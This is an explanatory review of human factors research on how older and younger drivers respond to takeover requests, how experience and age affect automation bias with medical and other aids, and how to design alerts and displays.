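The regulation also bars manufacturers from describing a system in a way that misleads customers about what it can do. A product's name is one of the first cues a buyer gets, and NHTSA argues that "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control, whereas other manufacturers use words such as "assist". California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* similarly treats "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" as false advertising under state law, because the cars could not drive themselves. By then, Tesla had added "(Supervised)" to the second name. Drivers can tell from this word that they have a job to do, but they still have to learn from the alerts what that job involves.

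## Older and younger drivers taking back control of a car

Tesla designed Autopilot's alerts for drivers who should already be watching the road, but under conditional automation, a driver may be reading or watching a film when the takeover request comes. The *takeover time* is the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input. The *time budget* is the time from the request until the car needs the driver in control. Some simulator experiments have found that older drivers have longer takeover times, as their slower reactions would suggest, while others have found no difference.

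### Three steps in a takeover

Huang and Pitts (2022), in *The effects of age and physical exercise on multimodal signal responses*, divide a takeover into three steps. First, the driver perceives the request and gets ready, with hands on the wheel and a foot near the pedals. The driver then works out what is happening on the road and chooses what to do. Finally, the driver steers and brakes.

Ageing could affect each step for a different reason. Weaker hearing or slower movement could delay the response to the request. Understanding the road takes attention and working memory (holding information in mind while using it). Both tend to decline with age, although decades of driving may help older drivers read traffic quickly. Less precise movement could make steering rougher, and a driver who knows this may brake harder to compensate. A better alert mainly helps with the first step, because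 a driver can't learn from a plain beep whether a faster car is coming up in the next lane.

### Responses to seven signals

Huang and Pitts measured only the first step. They put 24 people aged 20 to 26 and 24 aged 66 to 84 in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway. The takeover request was a red circle on the main screen, a series of beeps, a vibration against the lower back, or one of the four combinations of these. People kept their hands in their laps and their feet on the floor, and pressed the brake as soon as they perceived any signal.

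Each person did four drives, with 28 signals in each. In one drive they had nothing else to do. In another they watched a recorded talk, knowing a quiz would follow. In a third they estimated, when asked, how many seconds they were behind the car in front. In the last they did both tasks.

Before the drives, each person adjusted the beeps and the vibration until they seemed as strong as a signal to another sense, so someone with weaker hearing could have louder beeps. This makes the comparison between signals fairer, but it also removes a disadvantage that older drivers would have in a car with one fixed volume. The experiment also excluded anyone with impaired hearing or touch, so the age gap on real roads could be larger.

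The table gives average times in seconds from the signal to the first touch of the brake. The article reports separate times for the two age groups only for signals that used light alone or sound alone.

| Signal | Younger | Older | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1.003 | 1.092 | 1.047 |
| Sound | 1.186 | 1.354 | 1.270 |
| Vibration | – | – | 0.877 |
| Light and sound | – | – | 1.033 |
| Sound and vibration | – | – | 0.883 |
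| Light and vibration | – | – | 0.837 |
| All three | – | – | 0.834 |
| Average of the seven | 0.923 | 1.014 | 0.969 |

Older people were 0.09 seconds slower on average. The gap was 0.09 seconds for light alone and 0.17 for sound alone, and Huang and Pitts report no age difference for the other five signals. But the averages in the table show that the gap did not disappear. The mean times for those five signals must have been:

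$$\text{Older: } \frac{7 \times 1.014 - 1.092 - 1.354}{5} = 0.930 \text{ seconds}$$

$$\text{Younger: } \frac{7 \times 0.923 - 1.003 - 1.186}{5} = 0.854 \text{ seconds}$$

Older people were therefore still about 0.08 seconds slower. The experiment could not detect a gap this small for any single signal. The other signals barely narrowed the gap compared with light alone, but cut it by more than half compared with sound alone.

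All these differences are small. At 70 mph, a car covers about 9 feet in 0.09 seconds and 17 feet in 0.17 seconds. Regular exercise made no detectable difference to response times in either age group.

### Why combined signals helped older people more

Two signals give a driver two chances to notice the request, which helps most when each signal is easy to miss. Suppose an older driver misses any given signal for more than a second 30% of the time, and a younger driver 20% of the time. If missing a light doesn't change the chance of missing a vibration, the older driver misses both 9% of the time and the younger driver 4%, so the gap between them falls from ten percentage points to five. Huang and Pitts also cite laboratory research suggesting that the brain merges signals from different senses, and that this sometimes speeds up older adults' responses more than younger adults'.

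However, the number of signals mattered less than whether one of them was a vibration. Adding sound to the light saved about 0.01 seconds, while adding vibration saved 0.21. Drivers were also faster with vibration alone than with light and sound together. Huang and Pitts suggest that this is because touch was the least occupied sense, as people were watching the road or the video and hearing the engine, the tyres and the talk. The simulator did not move, so vibration may have less of an advantage in a real car on a rough road.

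The slow responses to sound may also depend on the beeps the researchers used. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which light alone was the least effective request, and disagreement over whether adding vibration to light and sound helps. The case for vibration is stronger because it also worked when people had to take control of the car. Huang's doctoral thesis, *Aging and Automation*, describes a later experiment in which requests that included vibration led to faster takeovers, though it did not compare age groups.

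In the braking experiment, a signal came every 25 seconds on average and the right response was always the same. People had nothing to decide, so a response time of about one second is close to the best a driver could do.

### Where older drivers lost time after reading

Li, Blythe and colleagues (2019) studied the later steps of taking back control in *Investigating the effects of age and disengagement in driving*. In their simulator, 37 people aged 20 to 35 and 39 aged 60 to 81 travelled in a self-driving car for one minute before a stationary car blocked the lane ahead. A written message and a computer-generated voice asked them to take over, and they had 20 seconds to do so. Each person did this once after watching the road and once after reading aloud from a tablet placed 45 degrees to their left, which kept them facing away from the road.

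| Average seconds after the request | Watching: younger | Watching: older | Reading: younger | Reading: older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel, feet on the pedals | 1.30 | 1.37 | 2.12 | 2.92 |
| First deliberate steering or pedal input | 2.60 | 2.35 | 3.10 | 4.47 |
| Indicator on for the lane change | 6.58 | 6.56 | 7.41 | 10.09 |

Older and younger drivers who had been watching the road took about the same time to take back control. Among drivers who had been reading, older ones were 0.80 seconds slower than younger ones to get into position, 1.37 seconds slower to make their first input and 2.68 seconds slower to indicate. Most of this delay built up after the older drivers had looked up and taken hold of the wheel, so a faster signal would not have removed it. They seem to have needed longer to understand the road and choose what to do.

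Some of the delay may have been caution, since drivers had 20 seconds and didn't need to hurry. But it also reduced the older drivers' safety margin, which Li and colleagues calculated as the number of seconds each driver was from reaching the stationary car, at their current speed, when they steered clear of it. Older drivers had a larger margin than younger ones after watching the road (11.96 seconds against 10.53) but a smaller one after reading (8.68 against 10.14). Nobody crashed, though one older driver who had been reading came within 1.4 seconds of the car.

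### Why other experiments found no difference

Hallie Clark and Jing Feng gave 17 drivers aged 18 to 35 and 18 drivers aged 62 to 81 either 4.5 or 7.5 seconds' warning before they had to take control. NC State's *Older Adults No Slower Than Young Adults at Taking Control*, a university press release, reports that the older drivers responded as quickly as the younger ones and that the longer warning helped them more. Körber, Gold and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of age on the take-over of vehicle control*, also found no difference in takeover time. But *Age-related differences in takeover performance* (2024), which compared 42 older and 40 younger drivers, found that the older group took longer to take over.

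Huang and Pitts suggest that the experiments disagree partly because they used different signals. Clark and Feng used sound alone, as did Körber and colleagues, while Li and colleagues combined text with a voice. However, Huang and Pitts's own results count against this explanation. They found the largest age gap with sound alone, so the experiments that used only sound should have been the most likely to find older drivers slower.

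The participants' ages explain little either. Li and colleagues' older group had almost the same age range as Clark and Feng's. A 2016 experiment by Miller and colleagues found no effect of age, even though its older drivers were 70 to 81. In the 2024 study, the older drivers averaged only 65.5 years and the younger ones 37.2, which should have made an effect of age harder to find.

Drivers' activities before the request fit the results better. Clark and Feng let drivers choose what to do. Younger drivers mostly used electronic devices, while older drivers mostly talked, which leaves the eyes free to watch the road. Körber and colleagues had people answer questions on a hands-free phone. Miller and colleagues had some people read from a tablet, but Li and colleagues point out that those drivers could stop whenever they liked. Drivers who read aloud with their faces turned away could not watch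 the road while reading.

Older people seem to use such freedom when they have it. In Huang and Pitts's experiment, older people spent 25% of the time looking at the video and younger people spent 37%, yet both groups scored 61.8% on the quiz when the video was their only task. Huang and Pitts suggest that older people may trust the automation less or may be allowing for their own slower reactions. An experiment with a compulsory task doesn't let older drivers protect themselves this way, so it probably overestimates how much slower they would be in ordinary use. It is still a fair test of how an older driver absorbed in a book would react.

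The 2024 study doesn't fit this explanation. Its older drivers also paid less attention to other activities and were less drowsy, but they still took over more slowly. The study used partial automation and placed its hazards about 8 and 39 minutes into the drive, so it differs from the other experiments in several ways.

All these experiments used simulators, so the difference between simulators and roads can't explain why their results disagree, but it could make all their estimates of the age gap inaccurate. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) warn that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. They cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The manufacturers' average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, compared with 0.69 to 19.79 seconds in published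 research. Because takeover times vary so much between situations, an age gap measured in one simulator can't be applied directly to the road.

Some of the experiments may also have been too small to detect a moderate age difference. In Li and colleagues' experiment, takeover times had a standard deviation of 0.87 seconds among drivers who had been watching the road. If Clark and Feng's drivers varied as much, their comparison of 17 people with 18 had less than a 40% chance of detecting a true difference of half a second. Their result rules out only a very large age difference.

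Even when older and younger drivers have the same average takeover time, the slowest drivers in the two groups can differ. Liang and colleagues note that takeover times are usually skewed, with a minority of drivers taking much longer than average. These drivers matter most when a manufacturer decides how long the time budget should be. In Li and colleagues' experiment, older drivers' times varied more than younger drivers', even after allowing for the difference between reading and watching.

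### Harder braking and rougher steering

The findings are more consistent on how older drivers handle the car after taking back control. Older drivers braked harder than younger ones in experiments by Clark and Feng and by Körber and colleagues. In the second experiment, they also braked more often and kept a longer time to collision. In Li and colleagues' experiment, older drivers' steering varied more (a standard deviation of 8.5 degrees against 5.2) and their peak acceleration was higher (2.95 metres per second squared against 2.26).

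Braking hard may be a sensible way to gain time to decide. Feng points out that it could also cause traffic problems, and a driver close behind may not be able to stop. In Huang and Pitts's experiment, older people pressed the brake harder than younger people (19.4 newtons against 15.2) even though there was nothing to avoid. Some of the difference may therefore come from habit or weaker control of the foot rather than a judgement about the road.

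In Li and colleagues' experiment, the difference in steering between older and younger drivers was about the same whether or not they had been reading. An older driver who watches the road may therefore take over as quickly as a younger one but still steer less smoothly. A designer who measured only takeover time would miss this. But larger steering movements are not always worse, because a driver may need them to avoid an obstacle.

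### Ability as a better predictor than age

Age is only a rough guide to ability, so measuring abilities directly might better predict how well drivers take over. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving*, tested executive function, the mental processes that control attention and action, in 35 drivers aged under 35 and 35 aged over 65. The tests covered updating working memory, suppressing a wrong response and switching between tasks. The drivers then had four seconds to change lanes to avoid a stationary lorry.

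Drivers who did better on the tests steered more steadily after the takeover. According to a later article by Schnebelen and colleagues, steadier steering correlated with working memory when drivers had been doing nothing else, and with the ability to switch between tasks when they had been playing an audio letter game. The older group did worse on the tests and, after the letter game, steered less steadily. Age may therefore explain part of the correlation, by affecting some other ability that the tests did not measure.

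*Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider set of abilities in 113 drivers aged 20 to 60. Each driver read a text on a side screen for about six minutes, then faced one critical takeover. A car blocked the lane eight seconds ahead while two faster cars approached in the next lane. Fifty of the drivers hit something.

The researchers searched 15 measures for the combination that best predicted who would avoid a collision, and kept five: spatial working memory, skill at following a moving target with a mouse, annual mileage, and two measures of the ability to suppress distractions or responses. Age and years since passing the driving test were not among the five. The strongest predictor was working memory, measured by how long a sequence of squares a person could reproduce. Drivers who could reproduce two more squares had 1.56 times the odds of avoiding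 a collision. For a driver with the average 56% chance of avoiding one, that would raise the chance to about 66%.

People who were better at suppressing distractions crashed more often. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that they had ignored the road to concentrate on reading and were slower to return their attention to it.

The model classified 70.8% of drivers correctly, whereas predicting success for everyone would have been right 55.8% of the time. This advantage is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the model by comparing all 32,767 possible combinations of measures on these same drivers. They counted drivers who crashed but were predicted to succeed and drivers who succeeded but were predicted to crash, then picked the combination whose larger count was lowest, breaking ties by total errors. The pedestrian reanalysis had a similar weakness, because it tested a group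 on the data that had produced it. The researchers also checked the driver model by shuffling the data, but only for the five measures they had already chosen, so the check doesn't correct for the search. The study included nobody over 60, the group in which age differences are most likely, so it can't show that age stops mattering for them once working memory is known.

Studying drivers with cognitive impairment would be a stronger test of whether ability matters. *Conditionally Automated Vehicle Driving Performance Across Different Cognitive Groups* (Hajian, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 people in three groups, each with an average age of about 75. Ten had normal cognition, ten felt that their memory or thinking had declined, and seven had mild cognitive impairment or very mild dementia. Each person responded to four takeover requests in ten minutes. The study found no difference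 between the groups in reaction time, steering or lane position. Curved roads at motorway speed caused large deviations in all three groups.

The result is encouraging but is weak evidence about safety. With groups of ten and seven people, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was about 1.5 standard deviations. Frequent requests to take over may also have helped the impaired group, because a driver who has just taken over is unlikely to have forgotten how.

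A more unusual finding is that middle-aged drivers may be the slowest to take back control. Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, measured how soon people pressed a button to take control after watching videos or sending messages. Drivers aged 36 to 60 reacted more slowly than younger and older ones. If this is right, comparing only people in their twenties and seventies leaves out the group that needs the most help.

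It is too early to base designs on this result. Only 27 of the 42 participants provided usable data, an average of nine per age group, and pressing a button is easier than controlling a car. The 2024 study also suggests the opposite. Its "younger" drivers, roughly half of whom would count as middle-aged by Wan and colleagues' definition, took over faster as a group than the older drivers.

Wan and colleagues also found that a score based on pupil size and eye movements in the five seconds before the request contributed more to their predictions of reaction time than age did (29% against 16%). The model classified 82% of test trials correctly, but there were only about 22 test trials, and a random split of trials can put the same driver in both the training and test data. The finding is still plausible because it agrees with the effect of reading in Li and colleagues' experiment.

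### When asking drivers gives the right answer

Drivers' opinions of alerts agree with their performance better than opinions of maps did. In *Age-Related Differences in Takeover Request Modality Preferences and Attention Allocation*, 24 younger and 24 older adults rated how easy it was to detect the same seven combinations of light, sound and vibration. Both groups found the combination of all three easiest, and drivers in Huang and Pitts's experiment also responded to it fastest. A designer who had asked drivers which signal was easiest to detect would have chosen well, with no reason to give the two age groups different signals.

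But the designer would not have learned from this answer that the sound was nearly useless. Light and vibration together were only 0.003 seconds slower than all three, and would not disturb a sleeping passenger. A signal that uses three senses may also be easy to notice but annoy drivers enough that they switch it off, as many Honda owners did with lane departure warnings.

Lo and Huang (2025), in *Directional vibrotactile takeover requests on a wrist-worn device*, tested a vibrating wristband with 20 younger and 20 older adults in a simulator. Some patterns moved from place to place on the wrist to indicate a direction, one stayed in fixed places, and one was a plain baseline. People took over faster with the fixed and baseline patterns than with the moving ones, and rated them more useful and satisfying. Asking people which patterns they preferred would therefore also have identified the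 faster ones, though it probably helped that they had tried the patterns before rating them.

Drivers also need time to recognise a moving pattern. Lo and Huang used gaps of 0.3 or 0.8 seconds between pulses, and participants responded faster with the shorter gap. If a driver has to feel three pulses to recognise the direction, the longer gaps alone add at least 1.6 seconds. Younger adults reacted faster than older ones to these vibrations, so vibration does not remove the age difference altogether, which agrees with the small difference that remained in Huang and Pitts's averages.

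In a US survey of 353 people about vibration patterns in a car seat, respondents preferred informative patterns, which describe the situation, to instructional ones, which indicate what the driver should do. They preferred to feel the informative patterns in the seat back rather than the seat cushion. But in a simulator experiment, drivers with and without hearing impairments reacted faster to a plain signal than to either kind of message, a result that designers would miss if they only asked people to choose between the two messages.

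People aged 65 and over also perceived the seat vibrations as more urgent than younger people did. That could be a reason not to strengthen alerts for older drivers, who already tend to brake hard. Huang and Pitts found no sign that the kind of signal affected how hard people braked, but they did not test whether a stronger signal would.

The plain signal may not be the best choice either, because reaction time measures only the first step of a takeover. A message about the hazard could delay a driver's first reaction by half a second but save more time later in the takeover, when the older drivers who had been reading lost most of their time. Researchers could test this by having older and younger drivers read until the takeover request, giving them either a plain or an informative vibration, and measuring how soon they choose a safe manoeuvre and whether they check the next lane before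 moving into it.

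## Wrong advice from automated aids, by experience and by age

A takeover request leaves the driver to decide what to do. Many automated aids instead recommend an answer, such as a diagnosis or a dose of medicine, and some of those answers are wrong. *Automation bias* is following an automated recommendation when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers test for it by giving people an aid that is deliberately wrong in some cases and counting how often they follow the wrong recommendations.

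### Reliance on good advice and on bad advice

Researchers need to measure how often people accept right advice and wrong advice separately, because following an aid is the correct choice whenever the aid is right. A person with good judgement accepts right advice more often than wrong advice, while a person who accepts all advice or ignores all of it has the same acceptance rate for both.

People may also agree with an aid because they had already reached the same answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes two ways to separate these cases from those where the advice changed the decision. In the first, people decide alone, then see the recommendation and may change their minds. The researchers count only the cases where the first decision disagreed with the aid. In the second, a separate group works without the aid. If 40% of that group disagree with a recommendation but only 10% of those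 who saw it do, the recommendation changed the decisions of about 30 of every 40 people who would otherwise have disagreed, an acceptance rate of 75%.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, show why tests should include both good and bad advice. People chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. An AI chatbot raised the share who chose the better fund by over 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, but cut the share by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one, a harm that testing only good advice would have missed.

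### Mammograms with supposed AI ratings

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison of experts and novices. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a rating presented as an AI system's. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

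| Radiologists | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when it was wrong | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The three groups did almost equally well when the ratings were right, so a hospital that tested the aid only on those cases would have missed the effect of experience. That effect appeared when the ratings were wrong, although wrong ratings led even the most experienced group to misjudge more than a third of its cases. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a rating that was too high, a mistake that can send a healthy woman for further tests.

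The radiologists did not read any images without the supposed AI, a limitation the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging also reports. Some of the 12 images may have been hard enough to misread anyway, so the whole drop can't be attributed to automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the study measures responses to invented suggestions, not to a working product.

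The share of wrong ratings was also high, at 30%. With that share, the figures in the table put the very experienced group about 9.5 percentage points ahead of the inexperienced group overall. If only 5% of ratings were wrong and people responded to right and wrong ratings as before, the gap would shrink to about 4 points. But they might respond differently, because people tend to check an aid less when it is nearly always right.

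### Scans read with and without AI

A 2025 experiment on brain scans included unaided readings, which the mammogram study lacked. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each assessed 20 scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm, which is a bulge in a blood vessel. Each experience group made 30 readings of those scans with the markings and 30 without.

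| Readers | Rated normal without AI | Rated normal with a false AI marking |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The groups were equally good at recognising these vessels as normal without the aid, so the inexperienced readers' later mistakes came from the markings rather than a lack of knowledge. But each group's 30 readings came from only three readers, so one unusually stubborn expert could account for much of the difference.

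*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) compared how radiology residents at two stages of training performed with risk estimates from a language model. Misleading estimates nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant cases. Residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation did about as well with misleading estimates as with good ones. Even with good estimates, the early-stage residents chose the right BI-RADS category for only 44% of malignant cases, so some of their errors came from a lack of skill that no display change would fix.

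In all three studies, less experienced readers were easier to mislead. The studies differ on whether experience gives full protection. Years of practice can't explain the difference, since residents were not swayed by wrong advice but very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study were. The form of the advice may matter. A marking on a blood vessel shows an expert something they can check immediately, whereas a rating of a whole breast image doesn't show what it is based on.

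### A medication aid that forgets

Some older people use automated aids at home with nobody to check the advice. Ho, Wheatley and Scialfa tested this situation in 2005, and Ho, Kiff and colleagues summarise the results in *A Model of Trust and Reliance of Automation Technology for Older Users*. Older and younger adults followed a simulated medication schedule while a computer reminded them what to take, when, and how much. Sometimes the computer gave no reminder, and sometimes it stated the wrong dose.

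Older adults trusted the aid more, missed more doses when it gave no prompt, and took more wrong doses when its advice was wrong. These errors were most common when the aid was highly reliable, but still common when it was right only 67.5% of the time.

The older adults kept checking, and they tended to look at the aid more than the younger adults did. Ho and colleagues suggest that memory was the problem, because a person can recognise a wrong dose only by remembering the right one. If so, showing the doctor's prescription next to each reminder might help, but urging older users to pay attention won't help much.

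Ho and colleagues also argue that older people rely too heavily on automation only when the workload is high. They cite flight simulations in which older adults noticed the automation's failures as well as younger adults did while doing two tasks, but noticed fewer while doing three. McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2011) tested workload more directly, at three levels, with an aid that was right 70% of the time. Heavier workload made younger adults comply with the aid more, even when it was wrong. Older adults performed worse as the workload rose but followed the aid at a similar, fairly high rate throughout. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that workload makes older people rely on an aid.

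In another early experiment, older people used an aid too little. McCarley, Wiegmann and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, had 45 younger and 45 older adults search X-ray images of luggage, some with an aid and some without. The aid caught 90% of the targets and raised a false alarm on 25% of the bags without one. It made only the younger adults better at telling bags with targets from bags without them. The result may differ from that of the medication task because a luggage image stays on the screen, so an older person can judge it without relying on memory. The aid's frequent false alarms may also have discouraged people from using it.

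### Chatbots and older adults

Experiments with newer systems don't settle which age group follows advice more. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 to judge two moral dilemmas about a runaway trolley. In one, a person can pull a switch to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, saving the five means pushing a man off a footbridge. ChatGPT then argued against each participant's decision.

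About 32% of participants reversed their judgement on the switch dilemma and 37% on the footbridge dilemma. Older adults changed their ratings more than younger adults on the switch dilemma. On the footbridge dilemma, older adults with lower cognitive test scores were more likely to adopt ChatGPT's position. Neither dilemma has a right answer, so nobody can say whether those who changed their minds were misled. Everyone also received a counterargument, and some people might have changed their answers simply because the researchers asked twice.

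*Algorithm, expert, or both?* (2025) suggests the opposite. Participants made a decision, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. The likelihood of following the advice fell by 0.36 percentage points with each additional year of age. If the trend is a straight line, a 70-year-old would be about 14 points less likely to follow it than a 30-year-old. These figures are for advice in general, so they don't show whether older people were better at rejecting bad advice.

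Studies of age and trust also conflict. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, a 2026 article, lists two studies in which younger adults trusted a technology more than older adults did and five in which they trusted it less. The technologies ranged from voice assistants to self-driving cars, so trust in technology may not be a single attitude that rises or falls with age.

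People's trust in an automated aid is a poor predictor of how they use it. In the trolley experiment, neither trust in AI nor experience with language models predicted who reversed their judgement, but low confidence in the first answer did. *Type of automation failure* (2004), a thesis, found that older and younger adults trusted an aid equally but relied on it differently. *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance* (Pak, 2012) reported that a slightly human-like aid changed trust mainly in younger adults but changed dependence in both age groups. In a 2026 study by USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, even trained aviators' self-reported trust was not enough to predict their use of automation, while a higher workload made them comply with it more.

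A designer would have to include wrong dose recommendations in a trial to find out which older users will follow them.

### An arrow that was too convincing

The aids in all these experiments gave advice, but an aid can also mislead by directing a person's eyes. Warden, Wickens and colleagues tested this in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* with an augmented reality headset, which overlays images on the wearer's view of the room. Fifty-six psychology students searched for one object among 48, all built from coloured toy blocks and many alike. Before each search, they studied a picture of the target for five seconds.

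The headset showed an arrow that pointed to the target wherever the student turned, a small map that marked the target's position, an icon that kept the target's picture in view, or no cue. The cues were always right for half of the students. The others knew that the cues might be wrong. In 2 of their 12 searches with each cue, a similar object replaced the target, and the correct response was to report that the target was not there.

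| | Correct when the cue was right | Correct when the cue was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
| Icon | 80% | 43% |

The map did about as badly as the arrow when it was wrong. Without any cue, students were right 65% of the time.

Even so, the arrow was the better cue on average. Weighted by how often the cue was right, people answered correctly about 76% of the time with the arrow and 74% with the icon, and they were about 15 seconds faster with the arrow. If people respond the same way whatever the error rate, the arrow leads to more correct answers than the icon when it is right more than 77% of the time.

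That calculation counts all mistakes as equally bad. In 100 searches, the arrow prevents about 7.5 more mistakes than the icon when the cue is right, and causes about 5 more when the cue is wrong. The icon is therefore the better choice if choosing a wrongly marked object is more than one and a half times as bad as an ordinary mistake, which could easily be the case for a soldier choosing a target.

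These percentages come from only 56 searches with each wrong cue. Warden and colleagues also compare them with students' overall accuracy without a cue. A fairer comparison would use only unaided searches in which the target was missing.

### How a planned cue displaces other evidence

The time the arrow saves is time that students would have spent looking at other objects. Warden and colleagues use a standard model of visual search in which a person checks objects one at a time and finds the target, on average, halfway through:

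$$\text{search time} = a + \frac{nT}{2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of objects, $T$ is the time to check one, and $a$ is the time to confirm the target and respond. With 48 objects at about 0.4 seconds each, the checking takes 9.6 seconds. A perfect arrow reduces this to a single check.

Students following the arrow could catch an error only by comparing the object with a fading memory of the picture, while students using the icon could still see the picture. Students took longer when the arrow was wrong, so some of them probably sensed a mismatch, but most chose the object anyway. Warden and colleagues tested no experts, but experts may be better protected because they can compare what they see with knowledge built up over years. The very experienced readers of brain scans knew what a harmless vessel looks like and could still use that knowledge when a marking was false.

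A cue can also draw attention away from things it doesn't mark. Warden and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which soldiers who saw cues in a headset became worse at detecting more dangerous targets that had no cue. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade press report, describes a similar effect in an eye-tracking study of radiologists. Their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag the cancers, and they looked at those cases less often and for less time.

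Readers seem to have taken the missing mark as a cue that the image was clear, although it wasn't meant as one. Similarly, some of Williams's drone pilots relied on the alarm to catch a drifting heading. Making the marks more salient could make this worse, because unmarked areas would then look safer by comparison.

### Advice after the person's own judgement

If advice stops people from looking, one remedy is to have them look first. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), people judged whether two faces matched. Some saw the AI's answer from the start, and others saw it only if it contradicted the answer they had just given. The published rates for the second group give these results:

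| | Correct before any advice | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 89.4% | 95.7% |
| AI was wrong | 74.4% | 62.4% |

People who saw the advice late followed it less than people who saw it immediately, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. Late advice still did harm when it was wrong, and the loss from wrong advice was about twice the gain from correct advice. An aid used this way therefore has to be right about two thirds of the time for the gains to offset the losses.

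Delaying advice until people have made their own judgment has also helped novices. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment from 2026, found this effect in trainee teachers. The risk is that beginners will cling to poor first answers and reject good advice. A trial with early-stage radiology residents would have to measure both the benefit and this risk.

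*Beyond AI advice* favours a stricter separation, in which the person and the AI judge independently and a rule combines their answers. Since the person never sees the AI's recommendation, it can't divert their attention from the evidence. This could suit a hospital that already has two radiologists read each scan, but it is of no use to someone managing their tablets alone at home.

### Uncertainty, warnings and explanations

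An aid can also show how likely it is to be right. In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, Bustamante and Bliss had people do several tasks at once while responding to alarms, some of them false. When the alarms showed how likely they were to be true, people responded to more of the true ones and fewer of the false ones. The benefit was clearest under high workload, when people had the least time to check for themselves.

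This remedy works only if the aid shows lower confidence when it is wrong. An arrow pointing to a lookalike with "95% certain" beside it would probably mislead more people than a plain arrow. Dratsch has suggested showing probabilities to radiologists, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), but the mammogram study did not test the idea. Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacy magazine, reports that pharmacists trusted a pill recognition system more when it showed its uncertainty. This added trust helps only if the pharmacists also catch the system's mistakes.

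General warnings given beforehand have a mixed record, and they don't identify which cases need checking. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. But Warden and colleagues had warned the students whose cues were sometimes wrong, and those students still failed 87% of the time with the arrow. In the investment experiment, people followed the chatbot just as readily when it came from a bank with a disclosed interest in the outcome.

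An explanation might protect people from wrong advice if they can find the flaw in it. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read an AI's reasoning, which sometimes contained a planted error. Those who spotted the error trusted the answer much less, but those who missed it trusted the answer nearly as much as when the reasoning was sound. Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice. Explanations are therefore likely to help experts more than novices, who need this protection most.

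Researchers have seldom tested these remedies on older people. The closest to a trial is a 2003 field study of Honeywell's Independent LifeStyle Assistant, a monitoring system installed in 11 older people's homes. Ho and colleagues report that the system withheld each medication reminder until the person had clearly missed the dose. People who responded well to this tended to keep taking their medicine unprompted in the two weeks after the reminders stopped, but there were too few of them for a statistical test.

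The delay also caused a mistaken reminder. One woman took her medicine a minute outside the period the system allowed, and half an hour later the system reminded her to take it. She remembered that she had already taken it and complained, but someone with a poorer memory might have taken a second dose.

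## Designing one display for everyone, for groups or for the individual

People who differ in experience or age often respond differently to the same display. A designer can build one display that works acceptably for all of them, offer different settings for groups or individuals, or build a display that adapts to each person. The choice depends on how much people's needs differ and how reliably a system can tell people apart.

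### Four design rules and a written standard

Whichever approach designers take, they should make critical cues stand out, use more than one sense for alerts, match displays to how users understand the system, and keep or replace useful natural cues, such as engine noise.

The FAA and its contractors use a detailed human factors standard for equipment such as air traffic control displays. The FAA published the standard's automation chapter in 2003, and Ahlstrom's *Human Factors Design Standard* (2016) is a later version of the whole standard. *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)* (Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz, 2021) contains a draft replacement for the automation chapter. In these documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

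The 2003 chapter requires designers to make failures "unambiguously obvious", and the 2021 draft requires a clear indication whenever the system changes mode. Oury and Ritter, in *Building Better Interfaces for Remote Autonomous Systems*, cite an analysis of aviation errors that supports giving priority to noticeable cues. The main problem was that people missed or misperceived information in about 75% of cases, and that they failed to understand it in about 20%. The most common specific problem, at 35%, was that people had the information but did not attend to it, which a more noticeable cue could help prevent.

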